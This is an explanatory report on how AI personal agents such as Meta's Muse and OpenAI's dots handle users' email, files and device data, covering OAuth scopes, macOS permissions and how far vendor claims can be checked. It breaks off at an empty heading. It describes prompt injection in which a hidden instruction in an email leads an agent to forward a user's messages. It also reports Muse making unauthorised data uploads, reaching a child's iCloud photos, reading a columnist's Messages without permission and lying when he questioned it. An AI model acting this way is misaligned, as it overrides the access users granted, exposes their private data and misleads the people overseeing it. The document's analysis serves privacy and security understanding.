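# AI personal agents with access to email, files and accounts: what can be verified about their data handling

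## What a personal agent can reach and what counts as verification

A personal agent is an AI system that uses a person's accounts, files or devices to carry out tasks for that person, sometimes unattended. A chatbot works on what the user types or pastes into the conversation and returns text, while an agent can open the user's mailbox and send replies itself. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains that a chatbot can help a user word a reply to a coworker's message, whereas an agent could in theory read the message, work out what the user would want to say and send the reply.

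Both use the same kind of language model, but an agent adds software that runs in a loop. This software passes the model's output to a tool such as a browser or a mail search, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is over. Software links to outside services are called connectors. The loop can also start without a new request from the owner. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work, a related product, can set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Anybody who knows the user's address can then start such a task by sending an email.

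Two companies handle the user's data. The account provider holds the mailbox or files, and the vendor runs the agent, mostly on computers that the user cannot inspect. A mailbox also holds password resets, medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to give the agent access to them. So it matters which of the vendor's claims a user or an outside reviewer can check rather than take on trust.

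### Muse and dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a technical post, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) mentions connectors for email, cars, homes, Instagram and Facebook, and says Muse can write its own connector for any other service with a programming interface.

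OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* gives scheduling, travel and budgeting as typical tasks. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Users can reach it from ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. At first only Pro subscribers had access, which OpenAI explained by saying that the feature needs a lot of computing power, as Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the cheaper Plus plan, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland to the regions covered. From that week dots could also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, after approval. OpenAI's *DevDay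 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole, so that figure is only an upper limit on the possible audience for dots.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a mailbox and a calendar and writes, "find my flight confirmation and put it in my calendar". The route below draws on Meta's account of Muse and on OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which describes connectors for business customers and came out three months before dots did. Some details may differ for a dot on a personal plan.

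1. The user's phone sends the request to the agent's machine. Muse's own apps connect to that machine directly. If the user writes in WhatsApp instead, the request also stays in the WhatsApp chat. At this point the phone and the agent's machine each have a copy of one short sentence.

2. The agent's machine passes the sentence to the vendor's model servers for inference, which means running the model on an input. The model returns an instruction, for instance to search the mail for "flight confirmation". No email has moved yet, but the model servers have received the request, along with whatever background about the user the software sends with it.

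3. The connector takes the search to the account provider, say Google, and presents an access token, a credential that lets an app use the account without the password. Google checks that the token's permissions cover reading mail and returns the matching messages. Mail search is blunt, so last year's trip or a spouse's booking may come along too. Google still has the originals and can log that the app called. OpenAI's ordinary connectors fetch material at the moment of the request and pass on only the retrieved passages, never the whole file. A separate type, the "sync app", works differently: it copies text into an encrypted index in advance and refreshes it every hour, so OpenAI may already have held the material before anyone asked for it.

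4. The results land on the agent's machine, and the vendor now has the text of the email. Sheasha calls Muse's machine the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse, and the credentials for connected services live there as well. In OpenAI's business product the results count as chat input, so the workspace's retention settings decide how long they last.

5. The email text then travels to the model servers, because the model has to read it to find the date and the flight number. This is easy to miss in descriptions of a private machine for each user. Meta does acknowledge it: Muse sends limited data out of the machine for inference and for telemetry, which is usage and fault reporting. A further set of models and classifiers inspects what goes into the main model and what comes out, looking for attacks among other things. The model servers, and any system that logs their traffic,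 hold the text for at least as long as the processing takes.

6. The model returns the details of an event and the connector writes them into the calendar. The calendar provider now has a new copy, and so does everyone with whom the user shares that calendar.

7. The agent may also keep something for later, such as the destination or a taste for morning flights. Among the sources for ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps such as Gmail. Logs of the task record what the agent did, and the chat keeps the agent's answer.

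After an agent handles a booking from a user's mailbox, all or part of the booking is also in the calendar, the chat, the agent's machine, and probably a memory file and some logs. The user can check the mailbox, calendar and chat directly, but can see the other copies only if the vendor chooses to display them. Deleting one copy may not delete the others. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete a file that ChatGPT saved separately, so a boarding pass could remain after the user deletes the chat in which the agent fetched it.

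### Five grades of evidence

Claims about these steps come with very different support, and it helps to sort that support into five grades.

The weakest grade is a vendor's claim with no supporting evidence. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reported one such claim at launch, Meta's promise that conversations with Muse are kept separate from advertising. The promise may well be true, but users cannot check it because they cannot see inside Meta's advertising systems.

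Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes an Activity view that lists what a dot is doing and has done, and lets the user select a task to go through its steps. This can reveal actions the user did not expect, such as an email search. But OpenAI produces the list, and any step its software does not record will not appear there. Users also cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories, according to OpenAI's help pages as quoted by Xcelcor.

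A claim gets a higher grade when someone who does not work for the vendor has tried to make it fail. Meta ran a private bug bounty for Muse before launch and then opened it to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. (Prompt injection is text in an email, file or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.) The evidence comes from researchers' attempts and what they publish about them, rather than from the offer of a reward. A successful attack proves there is a flaw, but a bounty programme with no reported flaws proves rather little, because outsiders can't tell how hard people looked or where.

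Enforcement by another party is a different kind of support because it does not depend on the vendor's good conduct. When a user connects an app, the account provider's consent screen lists the permissions, or scopes, that the app is requesting. If the user lets the app read a Google calendar but not change it, Google will refuse any attempt by the agent to change it, regardless of what the vendor has promised. Scopes limit what the agent can fetch or change at the provider, but not what happens to an email after the agent has fetched it.

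The last grade is hardware attestation. Some processors can run software inside a trusted execution environment, an area meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, and can issue a signed report of which software they loaded there. A reviewer who trusts the chip maker can check this report instead of taking the vendor's word about what is running. Muse did not have this at launch. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that Meta planned a "Confidential VM" for later in 2026. That name usually means a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment.

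Each grade applies to a particular claim, and a high grade for one claim does not guarantee the others. An attested machine can still run a program that misreads emails, and a strictly enforced scope can still be far too broad. A single feature often involves several claims. When a dot signs in to a website through 1Password, the user can see that step because they pick the login and approve it in 1Password. However, they have only OpenAI's statement that the password never reaches the model.

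### Why "never" is hard to check

One observation is usually enough to find out whether a control exists. A user can open the settings, disconnect the mailbox and ask the agent for the flight again. If the agent can't find it, disconnecting the mailbox had some effect.

A promise that something "never" happens covers every occasion, every copy and every member of staff, so no number of clean observations can prove it, though one counterexample would refute it. If a leak happens in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5%, so 300 clean runs are only just enough to rule out a 1% leak rate with 95% confidence. A much rarer leak could still expose many people if the vendor has millions of users. The calculation also assumes that the tester would notice every leak, so it may overstate what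 clean runs show.

A user's own tests usually can't settle whether a company's claim about data handling is true. In its August notes on ChatGPT Work, OpenAI wrote that usernames and passwords are "never seen by the model or used in model training". A sceptic could sign in with a unique throwaway password and later ask the model to repeat it. If the model did, the claim would be false, but a failure to repeat it wouldn't confirm the claim, because the model might have seen the password or been trained on it without being able to reproduce it. Meta's advertising promise is even harder to test, because the results can mislead in both directions. Someone who tells Muse about a trip to Lisbon might see hotel advertisements because of an earlier web search, or see none because no hotel was buying advertisements that day.

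Settings can make the two kinds of claim hard to tell apart. ChatGPT has a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Xcelcor, citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that the switch also governs training on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps. Anyone can confirm that the switch exists and stays off, but the claim that every training run respects it is of the "never" kind, and the switch's position is no evidence for that claim.

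The best way to verify that an agent won't do something is to make the act impossible and check the restriction. For example, a promise that an agent will never delete mail covers all its future behaviour, so it is easier to check that the agent's access token does not permit deletion, a limit the account provider enforces. This method only works for acts that need another party's cooperation, so it can't restrict what a vendor does with text already on its own servers.

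### Three questions that get confused

There are three separate questions about a personal agent's data handling: whether the data is secure against attackers, whether the vendor uses it only as promised, and whether the agent itself behaves as asked. Product announcements tend to use the word "safe" for all three, so readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The flight request shows that security, the vendor's promises and the agent's accuracy can each fail while the other two hold. A thief could break into the agent's machine and read the booking. A vendor such as Meta or OpenAI could use the destination for a purpose it had ruled out. The agent could enter last year's flight, or send the itinerary to everyone on an old invitation.

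Meta says Muse runs on a dedicated, secure virtual machine, a software-defined computer isolated from others on the same hardware. This isolation affects whether an attacker or another customer's agent can reach the data. It doesn't determine what Meta may do with the data, since Meta operates the machine and sends some of the data elsewhere for inference. Isolation also limits the damage a misbehaving agent can cause, but an agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong message.

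There are already reports of agents misbehaving without an attacker. Chen reports that Meta's internal testing before launch found unauthorised data uploads and that Muse had accessed a child's private iCloud photos. Sheasha, without giving details, admits that letting the agent run unattended on staff inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Approval steps are meant to address this problem. OpenAI has designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking, and leaves the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the user.

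Prompt injection falls under two of the questions. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the agent, while looking for the flight, obeys it and forwards other messages. The agent uses only permissions the user granted, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Messages could leak this way even if the vendor fully complied with its privacy policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

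## Account permissions: what OAuth scopes allow and limit

The scopes that an account provider enforces are part of OAuth 2.0, a standard that Google, Microsoft and many other companies use to give apps limited access to an account.

### How an agent gets into a mailbox

Before anyone can connect, the vendor registers its connector with the provider. The provider records the web addresses to which it may send users back, and issues a client ID that identifies the app. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes the next steps, which are similar for software that runs on a server, such as Muse and dots.

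1. The user chooses to connect Gmail, and the vendor's software opens a Google page in the user's browser. The link carries the client ID, the return address and the scopes the vendor wants. Google rejects the request if the return address doesn't exactly match a registered one. The software can also make up a long random string, the verifier, and put a scrambled version of it in the link: challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier)). Nobody can feasibly work back from the challenge to the verifier.

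2. Google signs the user in on its own page, so the vendor never handles the password. A consent screen then names the app and summarises the scopes, which the user can accept or refuse.

3. If the user accepts at least one scope, Google sends the browser back to the vendor's address with an authorization code. The code can't open the mailbox by itself, and the OAuth standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes.

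4. The vendor's software sends Google the code and the verifier. Google scrambles the verifier in the same way and compares the result with the challenge from step 1, so a thief who intercepted only the code can't use it. Google then returns an access token, a refresh token and a list of the scopes the user granted.

5. The software attaches the access token to every call it makes. Google compares the call with the token's scopes and refuses anything outside them. A token for Google Calendar, for example, doesn't open Google Contacts.

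6. When the access token expires, the software presents the refresh token and receives a new access token. The user doesn't have to be there, which is how an agent can read mail overnight.

7. The user can end the arrangement by removing the app on the provider's permissions page. The provider then rejects the refresh token.

Google controls the consent screen, the scopes and the expiry dates, while the vendor decides where to store the tokens and which of its systems may use them. Anyone who steals a working access token can generally use it. Google gives apps the option of tying the refresh token to a private key on one machine so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere, but this protection doesn't cover access tokens.

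Access tokens don't last long. Google says its tokens usually last one hour. Microsoft assigns its tokens a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

Refresh tokens can let an agent keep its access indefinitely if it is used regularly. Google's refresh tokens work until the user revokes them or they expire. One reason they expire is six months without use, according to Unified.to, which sells integration software. Microsoft's last 90 days by default for most apps, but Microsoft issues a new one at every use, so an agent that checks mail daily never reaches the limit. The old token remains valid after the new one is issued, and Microsoft tells developers to delete it securely.

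Changing the password does not reliably shut an agent out. Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes when the user changes the password. At Microsoft, the outcome depends on the kind of app. Apps that run on a server and can store a secret securely, which probably include cloud agents, keep their refresh tokens after a password change but lose them when the user revokes the tokens directly.

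### What the main scopes permit

The table below follows Google's own descriptions for Gmail. The wording for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 mail, comes from two independent pages that reproduce Microsoft's descriptions. *Permissions* gives setup instructions, and *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* is a reference entry for the version of Mail.ReadWrite that also covers shared mailboxes.

| Service | Scope | What an app can do | What the provider refuses |
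|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, such as sender and subject | Opening the body of a message |
| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Read all messages and settings | Sending, changing or deleting mail |
| Gmail | gmail.send | Send mail as the user | Reading the mailbox |
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Read, compose and send mail | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| Gmail | mail.google.com (full access) | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all mail | No ordinary mail operation |
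| Google Drive | drive.file | Work with files the user creates or opens with the app | Access to the rest of the Drive |
| Google Drive | drive.readonly | Read every file | Changing files |
| Google Drive | drive | Read and change every file | No ordinary file operation |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Read | Read the user's mail | Changing or sending mail |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete mail | Sending mail |
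| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | Reading the mailbox |

An agent with Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission but not Mail.Send can save a reply in the drafts folder, but Microsoft will refuse to send it. Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending. Its narrower gmail.compose scope covers both, so a Gmail user who wants an agent that only drafts has to rely on the vendor to keep it from sending.

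Google also sorts scopes into tiers by sensitivity. The gmail.send scope, which lets an app email anyone as the user, is in the middle tier, while gmail.metadata, which shows only labels and headers, is in the top tier. The tiers seem to reflect how much of the user's data an app can see rather than how much damage it could do. An app that uses a top-tier scope has to pass a security assessment if it stores the data on servers or transmits it.

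OpenAI publishes the exact list of Google scopes that ChatGPT requests. *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of its FAQ on Google data, lists gmail.modify as the only Gmail scope. For the calendar it lists calendar.events, which allows reading and changing events. For Drive the list includes the full drive scope, for actions that create, change, share or delete files. Access to contacts is read-only. Dots work through apps the user connects, so the same scopes probably apply to them. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that since 28 August users can connect several Google accounts at once, and each added account extends the same access to another mailbox.

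Users can choose which Google apps to connect to ChatGPT, but they have to accept every permission it requests for each one. Google's consent screen lets people accept some permissions and refuse others. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* gives the example of someone who grants an app access to their calendar but not their Gmail. But according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user who leaves a box unticked gets a message that ChatGPT needs all the requested permissions, with instructions to press "Select all". Someone who only wants ChatGPT to find emails therefore has to give it permission to send them too.

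Organisations have more say over which scopes are granted. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT administrator chooses which actions are available, and a Google Workspace administrator decides which scopes to approve. ChatGPT then requests only the scopes that the enabled actions need. A company could therefore avoid granting the full drive scope if it turns off every action that changes files. This may not help with Gmail, since gmail.modify is the only scope listed for Gmail.

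### One message out of 40,000

Suppose the mailbox in the flight example holds 40,000 messages, and the agent needs only the confirmation. With gmail.metadata, the agent could probably find that message from its sender and subject, but Google wouldn't let it open the message to get the departure time. The next scope up, gmail.readonly, would let the agent read all 40,000 messages.

Gmail has no ordinary scope that lets an app read full messages in only part of a mailbox. *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, a setup guide from the software vendor Enprivacy, describes gmail.readonly as the narrowest scope that can read full messages. Enprivacy's product searches only the inbox, but the guide says that this limit is in the product's own software and that the permission covers the whole mailbox. If a bug made the product search the archive as well, Google would return the results.

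A connector working properly will fetch the confirmation and perhaps a few near matches, but a faulty or hijacked one could fetch everything. At an assumed ten messages a second, copying 40,000 messages takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. That is slightly longer than a Google access token lasts, so the connector would use its refresh token to get another for the last few minutes. This broad access also increases the damage that a prompt injection can do.

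Google has a narrower scope for Gmail add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. It lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on. That suits a button beside an open email, but not an agent that works when the user is away.

If the boarding pass were a file in Drive, the user could select it, and the narrow drive.file scope would keep the agent out of everything else. But the user would have to find the file first, which is the job they wanted the agent to do. An agent that has to find something needs to search the whole account. In principle, the provider could run that search itself and give the agent only the matching message, but none of the ordinary Gmail scopes works that way.

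A general-purpose agent can request only the scopes its features need and still hold far more access than any one task requires. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive access if their features only touch specific files that a user uploads or downloads. This rule constrains a fax app or a photo editor much more than a general-purpose agent, whose advertised features include searching, drafting, sending and filing.

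### What scopes leave out

A scope specifies a type of data and the operations allowed on it, but not the purpose for which the data may be used. The token an agent uses to fetch a flight confirmation would also let it compile a list of the user's doctors, and Google would see valid calls in both cases. Google's policies restrict what developers may do with the data, but the token doesn't enforce those policies.

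Scopes can't limit access to particular senders either. A ChatGPT user can restrict an email-triggered task to a particular address or subject, but those conditions are part of the task and don't change the Gmail permission behind it. A limit to messages from an airline, for example, is an instruction to ChatGPT that Google doesn't receive. Enterprise customers can similarly block ChatGPT from entire shared drives, but they set that restriction in ChatGPT, on top of Google's permissions.

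Google offers a form of consent that expires after a set period, and it tells the app how long the refresh token has left. This limits how long an agent can keep reading but not how far back it can read, so an agent with one day's access to Gmail can still open messages from 2009.

OAuth scopes also don't control how data is used or retained after an agent retrieves it. OpenAI notes that where web search is available, ChatGPT may use information from a conversation to formulate a search. A hotel name from a private email could therefore end up in a query to a search service, although some connected sources restrict this. OpenAI says it does not train its general models directly on data from connected Google apps, with an exception for data that appears in ChatGPT's responses, such as a quoted email. The exception does not apply if the user has turned off model improvement. Google's permission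 system does not enforce any of these rules.

### Why revoking access leaves copies behind

Revoking an agent's access invalidates its token, which only blocks future requests. Suppose a user connects Gmail on 1 October, the agent reads 300 messages, and the user removes its access on 1 December. Google then refuses new requests, but the 300 messages remain wherever the vendor stored them, and Google cannot delete those copies.

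Revoking access may also take effect after a short delay. Microsoft's revocation rules concern refresh tokens, and an access token already issued may keep working until it expires, by default within 90 minutes. An agent could read a few more messages in that time.

OpenAI says that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories, which users have to review separately. Chats that a user deletes are scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Xcelcor reports that turning off ChatGPT's Memory stops a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories but doesn't erase what the dot already has.

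The Chinese and English editions of OpenAI's FAQ describe the handling of connected Google content differently. According to the Chinese edition, OpenAI keeps an indexed copy and deletes it within 30 days of disconnection. The English edition, from November 2026, describes access as requests need it and doesn't mention an index. One of them may be out of date. A user who revokes access can't tell from Google's side which description is right, because any index would be on OpenAI's servers.

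### How common is excessive access?

The published measurements don't show how many AI connectors request wider scopes than their features need, though they cover closely related questions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking language models to outside tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP plugins and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. It also reports that these plugins typically run directly on the user's computer with little or no isolation. Powerful access is therefore common among MCP plugins, and little prevents its misuse. But the 56% is not a rate of over-broad requests, because the counts cover what the code does rather than which permissions users granted, and some plugins, such as mail connectors, need the network to work.

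*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how agents end up with excess permissions. Its examples include an email summarising tool that can also send and delete mail without confirmation, and a connector that requests more scopes as it gains features but keeps them after developers drop those features. According to the catalogue, an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of every tool the agent has loaded. Read-only access to a mailbox and a separate tool for posting to the web are each fairly harmless, but together they are enough to leak a message. The catalogue doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

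OAuth places one limit on the accumulation of permissions, which is that a vendor can't add a scope to an existing grant without asking the user. OpenAI tells users that they may need to reconnect when an action is newly enabled, at which point Google shows them the new request.

Non-AI software also draws complaints about broad scopes. In the forum post *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer asked Asana, the project management company, to switch from drive to drive.file because the customer's organisation blocks any app that requests access to the whole Drive. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates pressure that individual users can't apply. A company's administrator can refuse a scope for every employee, which forces the vendor to narrow its request or lose the customer.

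### Finer-grained permissions

The most direct fix for the 40,000-message problem is to let an app describe what it wants in more detail. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published in 2023 as the internet standard RFC 9396, lets the app send a structured description alongside or in place of a scope name. The standard uses payments as an example: the app requests approval to pay a stated sum to a stated recipient, and the user approves that payment rather than payments in general. A request for the flight confirmation might look like this:

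```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "mail_search",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "sender": "bookings@airline.example",
  "received_after": "2026-11-01",
  "max_messages": 1
}]
```

The "mail_search" type and the last three fields are invented for this illustration. The standard supplies the format, but each provider has to define its own types and build the software that enforces them. If Google did this, it could refuse access to the other 39,999 messages. It still could not control how long the data it released was kept or how it was used.

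The large mail providers don't seem to have adopted the authorization_details parameter. Google's OAuth guide doesn't include it among the parameters that an installed app can send, and Microsoft's permissions reference for Graph is a list of named permissions.

MCP has made more progress, at least in its written specification. Its authorization rules build on OAuth, and its maintainers revised them several times in 2025. An app must specify which MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for a different one. A server can also request an extra scope when an operation needs it, so the app can start with few permissions. However, these rules govern access to the connector, which usually needs its own token for the mailbox behind it. If that token has the gmail.modify scope, a narrower MCP permission limits the app only if the connector enforces it.

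Deployed servers also fall short of the rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined how these servers implement OAuth and found flaws specific to MCP's design. It cites earlier work that found servers commonly reuse a stored authorization without checking who is calling, and other work that found many servers with no authentication at all. It also describes a proposal to give agents their own credentials, separate from the user's, so that a provider could restrict and audit what the agent did in the user's name. This might be more useful to an ordinary user than finer scopes, since it would create a record that the vendor doesn't write.

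Shorter grants of access are the easiest improvement to make with existing technology, and the big providers already partly support them. Google advises developers to request access only when they need it, such as when the user presses "Add to Calendar", and it also offers time-limited consent. Google Cloud administrators can force users to sign in again after 1 to 24 hours, but for outside apps this applies only to those that use the Cloud Platform scope, so it wouldn't cover a typical mail connector. Microsoft lets organisations change how long access tokens last, but not refresh tokens, so they can't use that setting to make an agent's access expire after a day.

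The main argument against finer permissions is that people would have to make too many decisions. An agent that runs 20 errands a day and needs a fresh grant for each would show its owner 7,300 consent screens a year. Most people would soon approve them without reading, and would then be no safer than with a single broad grant. Unattended work would also suffer, because a task that needs a new permission overnight has to wait until the user is awake to grant it. Vendors have a commercial concern too. Google warns developers that users may be less likely to consent the more scopes an app requests, and a user who grants only half of them ends up with an agent that fails in confusing ways. That may be part of why ChatGPT requires the full set.

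This is a strong objection to approving every message, but a much weaker one to a choice the user makes once, such as read-only or read-and-send, which would add one question when they connect the account. Microsoft's separate permission for sending shows that a provider can enforce that choice without further prompts. Approval cards inside ChatGPT can also stop an email before it goes out, but OpenAI's software shows the card, and Google would accept the request to send without it.

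### What the provider's own page shows

Users can check what access an app has been granted without relying on its vendor. Each Google account has a page showing its connections to third-party apps. According to Google's help text, reproduced in *How you can share your Google data with third parties*, a user can review which Google services an app requested, how much access it has and what it can do with the data. Microsoft accounts have a similar page.

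Users can compare the entry with what the vendor has published. ChatGPT's access to Gmail should match Google's description of gmail.modify, "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". If the entry includes permanent deletion, the app has more access than OpenAI lists. Someone who has connected both a personal and a work account needs to check both, because each has its own page.

After pressing "Disconnect" in ChatGPT, the user can also check this page to see whether the app is still on Google's list. If it is, the permission may still be valid, even if the vendor has stopped using it, and the user can remove it there.

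The list of permissions doesn't show which of the 40,000 messages the agent opened or what happened to them afterwards. An agent that signs in to a website with a saved password may not appear under connected apps at all, because it uses the site as its owner would, without an OAuth token.

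## Device access, browser sessions and self-hosted agents

An agent that runs on a phone or computer, or that uses its owner's browser, can reach mail, private messages and bank pages without an OAuth token, so its limits come from the operating system, the website or the agent's own software. Google can refuse a request that exceeds a token's scopes, but it can't control an email that the user's laptop has already downloaded.

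### Permissions on a Mac

macOS guards much of a user's data with a subsystem called Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC). When an app first tries to open the Documents folder, for instance, TCC looks for an earlier decision about that app. If it finds none, it asks the user and stores the answer in a database. Broader powers need more effort. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, users have to add an app to the Full Disk Access list themselves, and an app needs separate permission to control other apps.

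Full Disk Access lets an app reach nearly every file on the computer. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, quotes an Apple support document that lists messages, emails, photos and data from other user accounts. Apple warns that the app can read, change, delete and export all of this without asking. The Mac's Messages app keeps its history in a database file, so an app with this permission could copy years of conversations at once.

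The Accessibility permission exists for people who can't easily use a mouse, keyboard or screen. It lets an app read the text in other apps' windows and press their buttons. The Screen Recording permission lets an app take pictures of those windows, which a model can then read. An agent with both permissions can operate most apps on the computer, including programs whose files it can't open.

The table compares these permissions with the other routes that bypass account scopes.

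| Route | What the agent can read | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Nearly every file, including stored messages and photos | An entry in the Mac's settings, but no notice when the app opens a file |
| Accessibility | Text in other apps' windows | An entry in settings |
| Screen Recording | Anything on the screen | An entry in settings and usually a menu bar icon |
| Android notification access | The text of notifications from other apps | An entry in the phone's settings |
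| Signed-in browser | Whatever the website shows the account holder | Often nothing that separates the agent's visits from the user's |
| Saved password | Everything behind the login | Perhaps an email about a new device |
| Shell | Files open to the app that runs the shell | Prompts that name that app instead of the agent |

End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels between devices, so it doesn't block any of these routes. The messaging service Signal, for example, scrambles the text on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the servers in between can't read it. The recipient's phone then has the plain text in a notification, on the screen and in the app's history. An app with permission to read any of those can get the message without breaking the encryption. The sender gets no warning if that app sends the message to an AI company.

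### Browsers, passwords and the shell

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats whoever presents the cookie as the account holder, so an agent that operates the user's own browser can do whatever the user could do there. In a webmail tab it can read, send and delete email, and the user can't give it a read-only version of the session. A cloud agent with its own browser is a little easier to spot, because many sites list it as a new device.

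Browsers store cookies in a folder on the disk, and some don't encrypt them, so an app with Full Disk Access may be able to copy a session without operating the browser, then use it elsewhere. In its latest warning, Apple says such an app could "browse as you", including on bank and medical sites. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that macOS 27 protects the data folders of a hand-picked set of apps. Its author noticed the change when Firefox's folder became inaccessible from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app.

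Websites can try to keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase won't let agents access customer accounts and act for customers, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, according to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026). These bans work only if the site can recognise the agent, which is harder when the agent uses the customer's own browser.

A saved password is more powerful than a cookie because it still works after the session ends. Password managers encrypt their files, so copying a file isn't enough to reveal the passwords in it. But an agent that can see the screen can read a password whenever the manager displays it, and Apple says apps with its broadest control permission can capture every keystroke. A second login step, such as a code sent to the user's phone, limits the damage unless the agent can read the code too.

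A shell, a program that runs typed commands, suits language models well because it lets them do almost anything on a computer using only text. On a Mac, commands generally run with the permissions of the app that launched them. If a user gave Terminal Full Disk Access for an unrelated job, any agent working in Terminal has it too. Even without that permission, a shell can usually read configuration files in the user's home folder, where developers often leave access keys.

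### The iCloud photos report

The first report of Muse reaching data unexpectedly was Chen's article on 9 September, the day after launch, which said that Muse had accessed the child's iCloud photos in pre-launch testing. Muse could have reached the photos in several ways. A Mac often holds a copy of its owner's photo library, a browser signed in to iCloud can display the library, and a parent who grants access to a shared library may forget that it includes a child's pictures.

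Meta's test logs and the permission settings on the tester's device could be used to determine which route Muse took, but neither seems to be public. Chen's account is second-hand, so readers can learn little from it about how often this happened or whether Meta fixed the cause before launch.

### The Messages dispute

The best-known case involves Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, published on 23 September, Aten was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also offered to do the research and flagged a message from his editor about a deadline. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly choosing not to.

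TechRadar also reports that Muse lied when Aten questioned it. Language models often give wrong accounts of their own past actions, so even a confession from Muse would have been poor evidence. On 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) made the broader accusation that Muse uploads past and present Messages to Meta's cloud even when the user has told it not to.

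There are two competing explanations. ClawBeat's *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs tried to clarify how Muse scans notifications. Heer argues that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access, because Muse couldn't otherwise have uploaded his Messages database, and criticises him for not acknowledging it. Asking Muse about an old conversation is one way to tell these explanations apart. Notifications mostly contain new messages, so if Muse could quote a text sent years before it was installed, it must have had another source.

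Aten and Heer could both be right. A user might refuse access to Messages in Muse's own settings, then grant Full Disk Access so that the agent can tidy a folder. macOS would then let Muse open the Messages database, and only Meta's software could enforce the earlier refusal. The user would correctly remember refusing access, even though they had also granted a permission that Meta could correctly cite.

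A dated record of Muse's permissions on Aten's Mac would resolve much of this. TCC's databases record each decision and when it last changed, with a value of 2 meaning the user allowed access. But *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, a developer's forum post, reports that apps can no longer read the user's TCC database, even with Full Disk Access. Apple has moved it to a protected location, which makes it harder for malware to change privacy settings but also for users to produce evidence. Decisions about Full Disk Access are stored in a separate, system-wide database, which may still be readable. The settings page is easier to check, but it shows only the current permissions, which may have changed since the incident.

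Someone who set up monitoring in advance could learn more. 9to5Mac reports that from macOS 15.4, security tools can trace a permission request to the app that made it. A capture of the Mac's network traffic could also show how much data Muse uploaded, which would help distinguish a message history of several gigabytes from a single notification.

The coverage doesn't seem to include any such record, so the case rests on Aten's memory of the setup screens and Heer's reasoning about how macOS works. Heer's argument is strong if Muse copied the whole database, but it doesn't show that Aten understood what he was allowing.

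### The Signal dispute

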